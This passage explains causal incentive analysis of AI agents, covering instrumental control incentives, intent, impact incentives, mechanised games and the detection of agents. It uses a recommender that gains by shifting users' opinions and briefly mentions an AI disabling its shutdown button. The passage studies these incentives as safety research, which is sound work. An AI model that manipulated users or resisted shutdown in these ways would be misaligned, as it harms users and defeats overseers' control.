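The alternative decision therefore affects utility only through X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, for some set of observations pa, if under every optimal policy π\*

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa]

Everitt and colleagues explain the idea by asking whether the choice would matter if the agent could use its decision to influence X separately from everything else the decision influences. It would matter to the shop that advertises, because an advertisement that brought in no customer would lose money.

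This definition doesn't specify whether the alternative d can depend on the policy. Suppose X copies the decision, which is 0 or 1, and the agent gets utility 1 whenever X equals the decision. Both decisions are then optimal. If we have to use the same d for every policy, the policy that always chooses d is unaffected, so there is no incentive. If we can choose d separately for each policy, we can always pick one that stops X from always matching the decision, so there is an incentive. The 2020 definition by Carey and colleagues lets d depend on the policy, since it requires only that each optimal policy has some alternative that makes a difference.

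The graphical test for instrumental control incentives is simpler than the one for response incentives. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X (Theorem 18). The minimal reduction isn't needed, because it removes only arrows into the decision, and a directed path that starts at the decision can't return to it.

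For soundness, suppose there is no directed path from the decision to utility through X. Then either the decision has no path to X, or X has no path to utility. In the first case, X has the same value under every decision for a given noise setting ε, so setting it to that value changes nothing. In the second case, setting X to any value leaves utility the same. Either way, U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε) for every ε, so the two expectations are equal.

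To show completeness, let every variable along the path copy the one before it, so that utility equals the decision. The best decision is 1. If X took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, utility would fall from 1 to 0.

In the paper's larger diagram of the recommendation system, only clicks and users' opinions after seeing the posts pass this test. Users' original opinions fail it, although they passed the test for value of control.

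### Equal tables, different control incentives

A second pair of models shows that tables don't settle this incentive either. The decision D is 0 or 1 and has an arrow to W. X copies W. The agent earns 1 if X equals W, plus another 1 if D = 0. The graph has arrows from D, W and X to the utility, as well as D → W → X. Again there are two possible functions, with ε^W a fair coin:

- **Coin version:** W = ε^W.
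- **Flip version:** W = D XOR ε^W.

W is 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the decision, so the tables are the same. X always equals W, so the agent earns 2 if it chooses 0 and 1 if it chooses 1. The only optimal policy is to choose 0.

Now suppose the agent still chooses 0, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 1:

| ε^W | W after the actual decision | X in the coin version | Utility in the coin version | X in the flip version | Utility in the flip version |
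|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the coin version, the decision has no effect on X, and the utility stays at 2. In the flip version, X takes the opposite value from W, and the utility falls to 1. Only the flip version has an instrumental control incentive on X.

The graph has a path from D through W and X to the utility, so an incentive is possible for both W and X under the graphical test. An analyst who assumed independent potential outcomes would find an incentive for both. Under that assumption, X would match W half the time, and the expected utility would be 1.5 instead of 2.

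The problem can also arise when the rows of the table differ. Suppose W is 1 with probability 0.5 after a decision of 0 and 0.6 after a decision of 1, and the agent earns an extra 4 when X is 1. Choosing 0 is still best, with an expected utility of 4, compared with 3.4 for choosing 1.

If X took the value it would have had after a decision of 1, the expected utility would be 4.4 − m, where m is the probability that the two decisions lead to different values of W. The table allows any m from 0.1 to 0.9, so the expected utility could be anything from 3.5 to 4.3. There is an incentive unless m is exactly 0.4, but the tables don't show whether changing X would help or hurt the agent.

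### The mediation formula

For many models, tables are enough. In the full post example, the best policy is to show everyone a political post, for 0.54 expected clicks per user. Suppose users still saw the political post but had the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one. Three in ten of them would have shifted. Users who have shifted click on a political post with probability 0.7, and the others with probability 0.3, so the expected clicks are

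0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

This differs from 0.54, so the platform has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. We didn't need to know t, the share of users who would shift after either post, because the calculation uses only one of each user's two possible reactions.

The general version is the mediation formula, so called because X mediates between the decision and the utility. If the agent observes nothing and its best decision is d\*, then

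E[U_{X_d}] = the sum over x of P(X=x | D=d) × E[U | D=d\*, X=x]

The difference of 0.12 between 0.54 and 0.42 is a natural indirect effect. James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the idea in 1992, and Pearl developed it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). Everitt and colleagues describe an instrumental control incentive as a natural indirect effect that is present under every optimal policy.

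The size of the effect depends on the starting point. If we start with the apolitical post and change only the opinions to what they would be after a political one, expected clicks rise by 0.09, from 0.29 to 0.38. We can therefore attribute either 0.12 or 0.09 of the political post's total advantage of 0.25 to changed opinions. The definition of the incentive uses 0.12 because it starts from the optimal policy.

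Pearl's conditions for using the formula appear in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016). In terms of the post example, and allowing for any background variables that the analyst takes into account, they are:

- Nothing else affects both the post and the clicks.
- Nothing else affects both the opinion and the clicks.
- Nothing else affects both the post and the opinion.
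- A user's opinion after one post is independent of whether they would click, with any given opinion, on the other post.

The post example meets all four conditions because each variable has its own independent noise and there are no other variables.

The models with W violate the second condition because W affects both X and the utility. An analyst could normally handle this by calculating the effect separately for each value of W, but here the decision affects W, so the nested counterfactual needs two values of W for the same coin toss. The value under the actual decision directly affects the utility, and the value under the alternative decision determines X. The tables give the probabilities of each value separately, but not their joint probabilities.

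An analyst who used the formula anyway would reason that X always equals W in the data, so the agent earns 2 after choosing 0, whatever X is. The formula then gives 2 for both versions, which is wrong for the flip version.

The fourth condition is one of the untestable assumptions that come with independent errors. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) notes that the mediation formula gives an exact answer in models with independent errors, but only bounds are available in the weaker models that Richardson and Robins prefer.

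In the post example, without independent errors, the figure of 0.42 could be anything from 0 to 0.6. That range includes 0.54, so we couldn't be sure that the platform had any incentive to influence opinions. The tables are enough here only because the definition of a structural causal influence model includes independent errors.

### Strength and purpose

Like the graphical tests in the previous section, these two don't measure how strong an incentive is. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often incentives are present when the graph allows them.

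A confirmed incentive may not be the one a designer wants. For example, an AI system can respond to its shutdown button by disabling it. Conversely, an instrumental control incentive can protect users. The platform that gains 2 from a political post and loses 10 from each shift in opinion does best with apolitical posts, which give it an expected payoff of −3. If it still showed apolitical posts but its users had the opinions that political posts would have produced, its expected payoff would be −6. The platform has an instrumental control incentive on opinion because it benefits from leaving opinions alone.

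The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so it also covers influence that the agent would rather avoid. Suppose the platform still gains 2 from a political post but loses only 1 from each shift. The political post is now best, with an expected payoff of 1.4. If the platform showed that post but users had the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one, the expected payoff would be 1.7. The platform therefore has an incentive in the formal sense, even though it loses money from the shifts and only tolerates them.

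To get closer to an agent's reasons, Carey compares the incentive with two definitions of intent. Both compare the optimal policy with a worse one:

- **Additive intent:** the worse policy would do at least as well as the optimal one if X took the value it has under the optimal policy.
- **Subtractive intent:** the optimal policy would do no better than the worse one if X took the value it has under the worse policy.

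Either definition can also cover a set of variables, provided that no smaller set would do. Additive intent is equivalent to an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, and subtractive intent is new in Carey's thesis. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive.

In the post example, the platform has neither kind of intent to influence opinions. Even with the opinions that political posts produce, apolitical posts would get only 0.38 expected clicks, less than the 0.54 that political posts get. Even with the opinions that apolitical posts produce, political posts would get 0.42, more than the 0.29 that apolitical posts get. So the platform benefits from changing opinions, but it would show political posts even if they didn't change opinions.

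In the flip version of the model with W, the agent has subtractive but not additive intent to influence X. If the agent chose 0 but X took the value it has after a choice of 1, the utility would fall from 2 to 1, which is what the agent would have got by choosing 1. If the agent chose 1 but X took the value it has after a choice of 0, X wouldn't match W and the utility would be 0. This case seems to count against using the incentive as a guide to the agent's purposes, because X equals W whichever decision the agent makes, and the agent chooses 0 only for the separate bonus.

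Carey acknowledges that measuring the strength of these incentives would require comparing worlds that can't both happen. He suggests either assuming independence or finding definitions that are easier to test. One candidate is the interventional indirect effect, which the 2025 paper on indirect effects describes as a substitute for the natural indirect effect. The analyst gives each user an opinion drawn at random, with the frequencies another post would produce across users, instead of the opinion that particular user would have had after seeing that post.

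In the post example, the interventional effect is 0.12, the same as the natural effect. In both versions of the model with W, it is zero, because a randomly drawn X matches W half the time whichever decision's frequencies it is drawn from. This measure depends only on the tables, and it avoids attributing an incentive to an agent that has nothing to gain from influencing X. But it doesn't show that the decision changes X in every individual case in the flip version.

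### Side effects

An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that affects the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues note that if a variable has no path to utility, there is no such incentive, even if every optimal policy changes the variable in the same way.

This limits what a designer can achieve by removing the incentive. For the recommendation system, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences, instead of actual clicks. Opinions changed by the posts then have no path to the reward. The predictions mustn't reflect those changes either, so the designer could train the model on posts that users see one at a time.

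Carey's version of the proposal rewards the platform for the clicks that users would have given if they had seen inert posts, which leave their preferences unchanged. This removes the incentive to change users' opinions. But if the apolitical post is the inert one, the platform earns 0.42 from a political post and 0.29 from an apolitical one, so it still shows everyone the political post, and the opinions of 60% of users still shift.

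Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its values differ on average by more than some threshold from its values under a baseline policy. A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if both the variable and some utility node are descendants of the decision.

The noise matters here too, because if the baseline is to show only apolitical posts, the share of users whose opinions end up different is 0.9 − 2t, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Carey points out that a designer can avoid this problem by comparing overall distributions instead of individual users. Here that means comparing shift rates of 0.6 and 0.3, both of which an experiment can measure.

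A designer could also reduce the agent's reward whenever opinions depart from the baseline. The agent would then have an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because keeping them near the baseline would increase its reward. Carey suggests this approach for cases where the designer also wants to protect opinions from outside influences, such as politically motivated content creators. Removing the incentive is better if users should remain free to develop new interests.

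### Several decisions and different models of one agent

The definitions in this section cover a single decision. With several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the policy at another. In Carey's example, an agent enters two digits to open a lock whose code is 9-9. If it enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is. The graphical tests can still rule out incentives. If the criterion for an incentive at one decision isn't met when the analyst treats the other decisions as chance nodes, the incentive is absent whatever the policies at those decisions.

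The result can also depend on how the analyst models the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of a program that learns to predict the reward from each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the utility in the model is the reward itself, the next state lies on a path from the action to the utility, so the next state admits an instrumental control incentive. The analyst could instead set the utility to the program's prediction, which depends only on the current state and the action. The next state then has no path to the utility and the incentive disappears, although the program is the same and could do the same harm to its environment.

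## Agents that adapt to interventions, and which model later studies use

When a system contains an agent, knowing the correct probability tables, functions and noise distributions may not be enough to predict an intervention's effect. The analyst also has to know whether the agent learns of the intervention before it chooses its policy.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of a Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because watering makes his grass green. Suppose someone replaces the grass with a variety that needs less water. In this illustrative version, a green lawn is worth 10 to Mr Jones and watering costs him 2:

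| | Chance of a green lawn if watered | Chance if not watered | Payoff from watering | Payoff from not watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old grass | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| New grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 | 8 |

Mr Jones waters his lawn when it has the old grass. If he hears about the new grass, he stops watering, and the lawn is green with probability 0.8. If he doesn't hear about it, he keeps watering, and the probability is 0.9. Rewriting the probability table for the grass as a function with noise would give the same two probabilities and no reason to prefer either.

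Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if agents can adapt their policies to it, and post-policy if they can't. The distinction depends on what agents know when they choose their policies, not on the order of events in the game.

Of the incentive concepts in the last two sections, value of information and value of control let the agent pick a new policy after the change, while response incentives and instrumental control incentives hold the policy fixed.

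### Mechanism variables

To show both kinds of intervention in one diagram, the modeller gives every variable an extra parent called a mechanism variable. Its value is the original variable's whole table or function, or the policy if the original variable is a decision. The original variables are called object-level variables.

In the lawn example, the original graph has one arrow, from the sprinkler to the grass. The new graph adds an arrow from the watering policy to the sprinkler and one from the grass mechanism to the grass. It also adds an arrow from the grass mechanism to the watering policy, because Mr Jones chooses his policy based on how grass responds to water.

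A pre-policy intervention changes the grass mechanism, which affects the watering policy through that last arrow. A post-policy intervention acts on the grass itself. No arrow runs from the grass to the policy, so Mr Jones keeps watering as before.

Hammond and colleagues say that the two kinds of intervention are essentially equivalent if there is only one agent and it remembers enough. That seems too strong, because Mr Jones is the only agent here, yet the two interventions give him different chances of a green lawn. It does hold for interventions on his one decision.

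Mechanism variables are easy to confuse with exogenous variables because both appear as extra parents. In the post example, the value of the mechanism variable for opinion is the whole probability table, with shift rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The value of the exogenous variable ε^O is one user's random draw, such as 5. Changing the mechanism changes the odds for every user, while changing the draw affects only that user's outcome. Mechanism variables don't require exogenous variables, since their values can be ordinary probability tables.

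Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), explain the difference between mechanism and object-level interventions by imagining an agent that faces the same situation many times and learns from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention stays in place for every round, so the agent can adjust to it. An object-level intervention happens in a single round after the agent has finished learning. The noise varies from round to round even without an intervention.

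Independent errors don't rule out arrows between mechanism variables. These arrows can form a cycle, for example when two agents each choose the best policy given the other's policy.

### Causal games

A causal game extends the table-based causal influence diagram to several agents. Every variable except the decisions has a table, and the game becomes a causal Bayesian network once all the agents have chosen policies. A structural causal game has functions and noise instead of tables, and becomes an SCM once the agents choose deterministic policies. Both are in the last column of the grid of nine models described earlier.

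The modeller turns either game into a mechanised game by adding mechanism variables and a rule for how agents choose policies. The usual rule is that each agent chooses a best response to the others' policies. Other rules can describe agents that settle for a good enough policy.

Hammond and colleagues use this to analyse their job market example, in which a firm's hiring system observes workers' education but not their temperament. Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to a worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

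This game has several equilibria. In some, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm's policy for graduates can then be anything, because there are no graduates. In others, everyone goes and the firm hires all the graduates. In the mixed equilibrium described earlier, half of the hard workers go.

Now suppose that a government takes the choice about university away from workers. With the payoffs above, a worker's expected payoff is:

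| Intervention | The firm doesn't know | The firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of workers | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

If the firm doesn't know that everyone has to go to university, it keeps its old policy, and the result depends on which equilibrium it was in. In the worst case, that policy is to reject graduates, so everyone pays for university and nobody gets a job. If the firm does know, it realises that a degree no longer reveals anything about temperament. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 from hiring an applicant and −0.5 from rejecting one, so it hires everyone.

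Tables are enough for all of these figures. According to Hammond and colleagues, a structural causal game is worth the extra detail only for questions that would also require an SCM, such as counterfactual ones.

Noise also doesn't determine which policies agents would have chosen in a counterfactual game. Suppose an analyst knows which equilibrium the agents were in, and asks what would have happened if the agents had known about a different rule for university admissions. They might have chosen different policies, and the new game may have several equilibria. The analyst could recompute every policy, or keep the policies that the intervention can't influence and recompute the rest. Hammond and colleagues mainly take the first approach because it is simpler, although it can discard relevant evidence. They also provide an algorithm for the second.

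### Interventions that only some agents know about

The division into pre-policy and post-policy assumes that either every agent knows about an intervention or none does. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, drop this assumption. They prove that any intervention can be built from four basic operations:

1. Change an object-level variable's table.
2. Change a mechanism variable, which can mean changing how an agent chooses its policy.
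3. Add an object-level variable.
4. Remove an object-level variable.

They also prove that these operations can be ordered to match what each agent knows. The analyst applies the first operations, fixes the policies of the agents who know of no later ones, and then moves on to the next operations. If one agent has false information, a later operation can undo an earlier one.

Their version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why partial knowledge matters. Alice and Bob each get one year in jail if both cooperate with each other and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Each serves less time by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total.

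Suppose someone changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Cooperating is now one of her possible equilibrium choices. If she picks between cooperating and defecting at random while Bob still defects, their expected total jail time rises to 4.5 years, even though the new rule made one outcome better and none worse.

Agents can also benefit from intervening on their own policies. In another example from the paper, the first player's best action is the same whatever the second player does, and leads to a payoff of 2. If the first player publicly commits to the other action, the second player responds differently and the first player gets 3. This commitment has to be modelled as an intervention on the first player's policy variable, because the second player wouldn't know about an intervention on the action alone when choosing a policy.

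The method works with tables throughout. Its main limitation is computational, since the calculations are intractable in general.

### Finding the agents in a system

So far, the modeller has decided which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues want to settle this by experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would choose a different policy if their actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

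Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U.

The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and with probability 0.3 if it goes left. If the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has had a chance to learn this, it will go left. The mouse will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

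The procedure for finding agents starts with a list of variables and their mechanism variables, and goes like this:

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of variables, hold everything else fixed and change the first. If the second changes in at least one such test, draw an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, this gives arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the policy.
2. **Find what the agent values for its own sake.** For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response persists when the first mechanism's object-level variable no longer affects anything. The mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is, because U had no further effects to begin with. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice.
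3. **Check that the response has a purpose.** Stop the responding variable from affecting anything, and see whether its mechanism still responds. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese. An arrow that passes the tests in steps 2 and 3 is called terminal.
4. **Label the variables.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

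The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from the mechanism of U to the policy, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents choose optimally in every situation, break ties consistently and can learn about each mechanism intervention. Different agents must also have separate decisions and utilities. If a person and a robot share a utility, as they do in a well-known model of AI assistance, the procedure incorrectly identifies them as a single agent.

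Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what is included in it. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. Likewise, an AI system whose policy no longer changes after training is usually an agent only together with its training process.

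### Checking an incentive analysis

Mechanism variables also reveal a weakness in the graphical tests for incentives. The previous section described a proposal to reward a recommendation system for clicks predicted by a model of users' original preferences. According to the graphical test, this removes the incentive to influence users' later opinions.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the developers train the model on past clicks. If users started to react differently to recommended posts, the click data would change, and so would the predictions and the system's best policy. The system would then be adapting to how its posts change opinions, which is the behaviour the proposal was meant to prevent. Training on clicks leaves the ordinary diagram unchanged, but it adds an arrow to the mechanised diagram from the mechanism for later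 opinions to the mechanism for the reward.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical tests only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. This is a serious restriction for AI systems, because developers often train one part of a system on data that another part has influenced.

The procedure also helps with Paul Christiano's example of a program that predicts rewards and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues model the program as two agents, a critic that tries to predict rewards accurately and an actor that tries to choose the action the critic rates highest. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its environment. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent definitions don't apply to it. If the modeller leaves out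 the critic's predictions and keeps only the action, the next state and the reward, the diagram has a single agent again, with an instrumental control incentive on the state.

### Can anyone run these experiments?

A reader commenting on the forum post that announced *Discovering Agents* objected that the paper's definition works well only once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. The reader found it unclear what counts as a policy in a physical system, and asked whether a spinal reflex does and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a wish to save its queen. The reader thought the paper gave some conceptual clarity but mostly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

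One of the paper's authors agreed that the formalism relies on this division, and said that an appendix derives it from repeated play of the same game. On the reflex, the author replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, and that the agency therefore belongs to evolution, as the thermostat's belongs to its designers.

Another commenter argued that agents capable of reflection can change their policy in response to a single event. This weakens the argument from repeated play, which assumes that policies stay fixed within a round. An AI system that reads about an intervention halfway through a task might well be such an agent.

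A third concern was running time, which the author estimated grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the running time grows faster because the basic procedure also tests each pair under every setting of the other variables. With 10 yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs, each tested under 256 settings of the other eight variables. More efficient methods exist, according to the paper, but they usually require further assumptions.

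The author replied more broadly that these models are mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, so it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. When a commenter pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions "empirical data" and "real systems", the author conceded that this reply was too strong. The author now held that it matters that someone could run the experiments in principle, because that gives claims about agents a definite meaning. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but the procedure is still mainly useful for thought experiments and for software that researchers can rerun at will.

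### What an adaptive agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to adapt well. They consider agents that choose a good policy for each of many changes to their environment, so the changes are pre-policy interventions. They allow local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it or swapping yes and no.

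Their first theorem is that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the optimal policies under all these interventions determine a causal Bayesian network over every variable that influences the agent's utility.

We can infer probabilities from an agent's policy. Suppose an agent predicts whether it will rain and earns 1 for being right, and we don't know the probability of rain, p. We tell the agent that, with probability r, something will keep the day dry, and that otherwise the weather will be unaffected. Rain now has probability (1 − r)p, and an optimal agent predicts rain as long as this is above 0.5. If it switches to predicting a dry day when r reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. We can then fix another variable, such as air pressure, at different values. If the switching point moves, air pressure influences rain.

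The proof uses the same idea on a larger scale to find the mixtures at which the best decision changes. The theorem holds only for "almost all" problems because a variable's influence is hidden in some finely tuned ones, for instance when the variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average.

A second theorem shows that we can still recover an approximate network from agents whose policies fall slightly short of optimal, though weak causal links may be missing. When the shortfall is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also recovered networks from imperfect agents in 1,000 simulated environments. A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximately correct network is enough to find good policies.

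The theorems apply only if the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility. Prediction tasks meet this condition, but the post example doesn't, because posts change opinions, which affect clicks.

Richens and Everitt derive their results for causal Bayesian networks and say that adapting them to other frameworks is straightforward. This is true of the network's graph and probabilities. But an optimal policy depends only on expected utilities, which depend only on the network's probability tables, so nobody could work out from optimal policies alone a quantity like t, the share of users who would shift after either post. An agent can therefore adapt perfectly without having learned an SCM. The theorems also concern what an observer could work out from the agent's policies, and don't show that the agent itself reasons with a causal model.

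### The models side by side

The choice of model in these studies doesn't always match what their questions require:

| Study | Model | Main question | Are tables enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Functions and noise | Which variables does an optimal agent respond to or gain by influencing? | Not always |
| Kenton and colleagues | Functions and noise, with mechanism variables | Which variables are decisions and utilities? | Yes |
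| Hammond and colleagues, causal games | Tables | How do interventions affect games? | Yes |
| Hammond and colleagues, structural causal games | Functions and noise | What would have happened in a game? | Not always |
| Mishra and colleagues | Tables | What if only some agents know about an intervention? | Yes |
| Richens and Everitt | Tables | What must an adaptive agent have learned? | Yes |

Surprisingly, Kenton and colleagues use SCMs, even though every step of their procedure compares probabilities under different interventions and none requires working out what would have happened to the same mouse on the same occasion. SCMs make it convenient to handle cycles between mechanisms, which a causal Bayesian network can't have. But Hammond and colleagues also allow such cycles in games that use probability tables, by considering every combination of policies in which each is rational given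 the others.

Work on harm and blame is more likely to need structural functions. For example, whether a political post harmed a particular user depends on whether that user's opinion would have shifted without it, which probability tables alone don't determine. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers have used closely related causal models to define harm, blame and intent.
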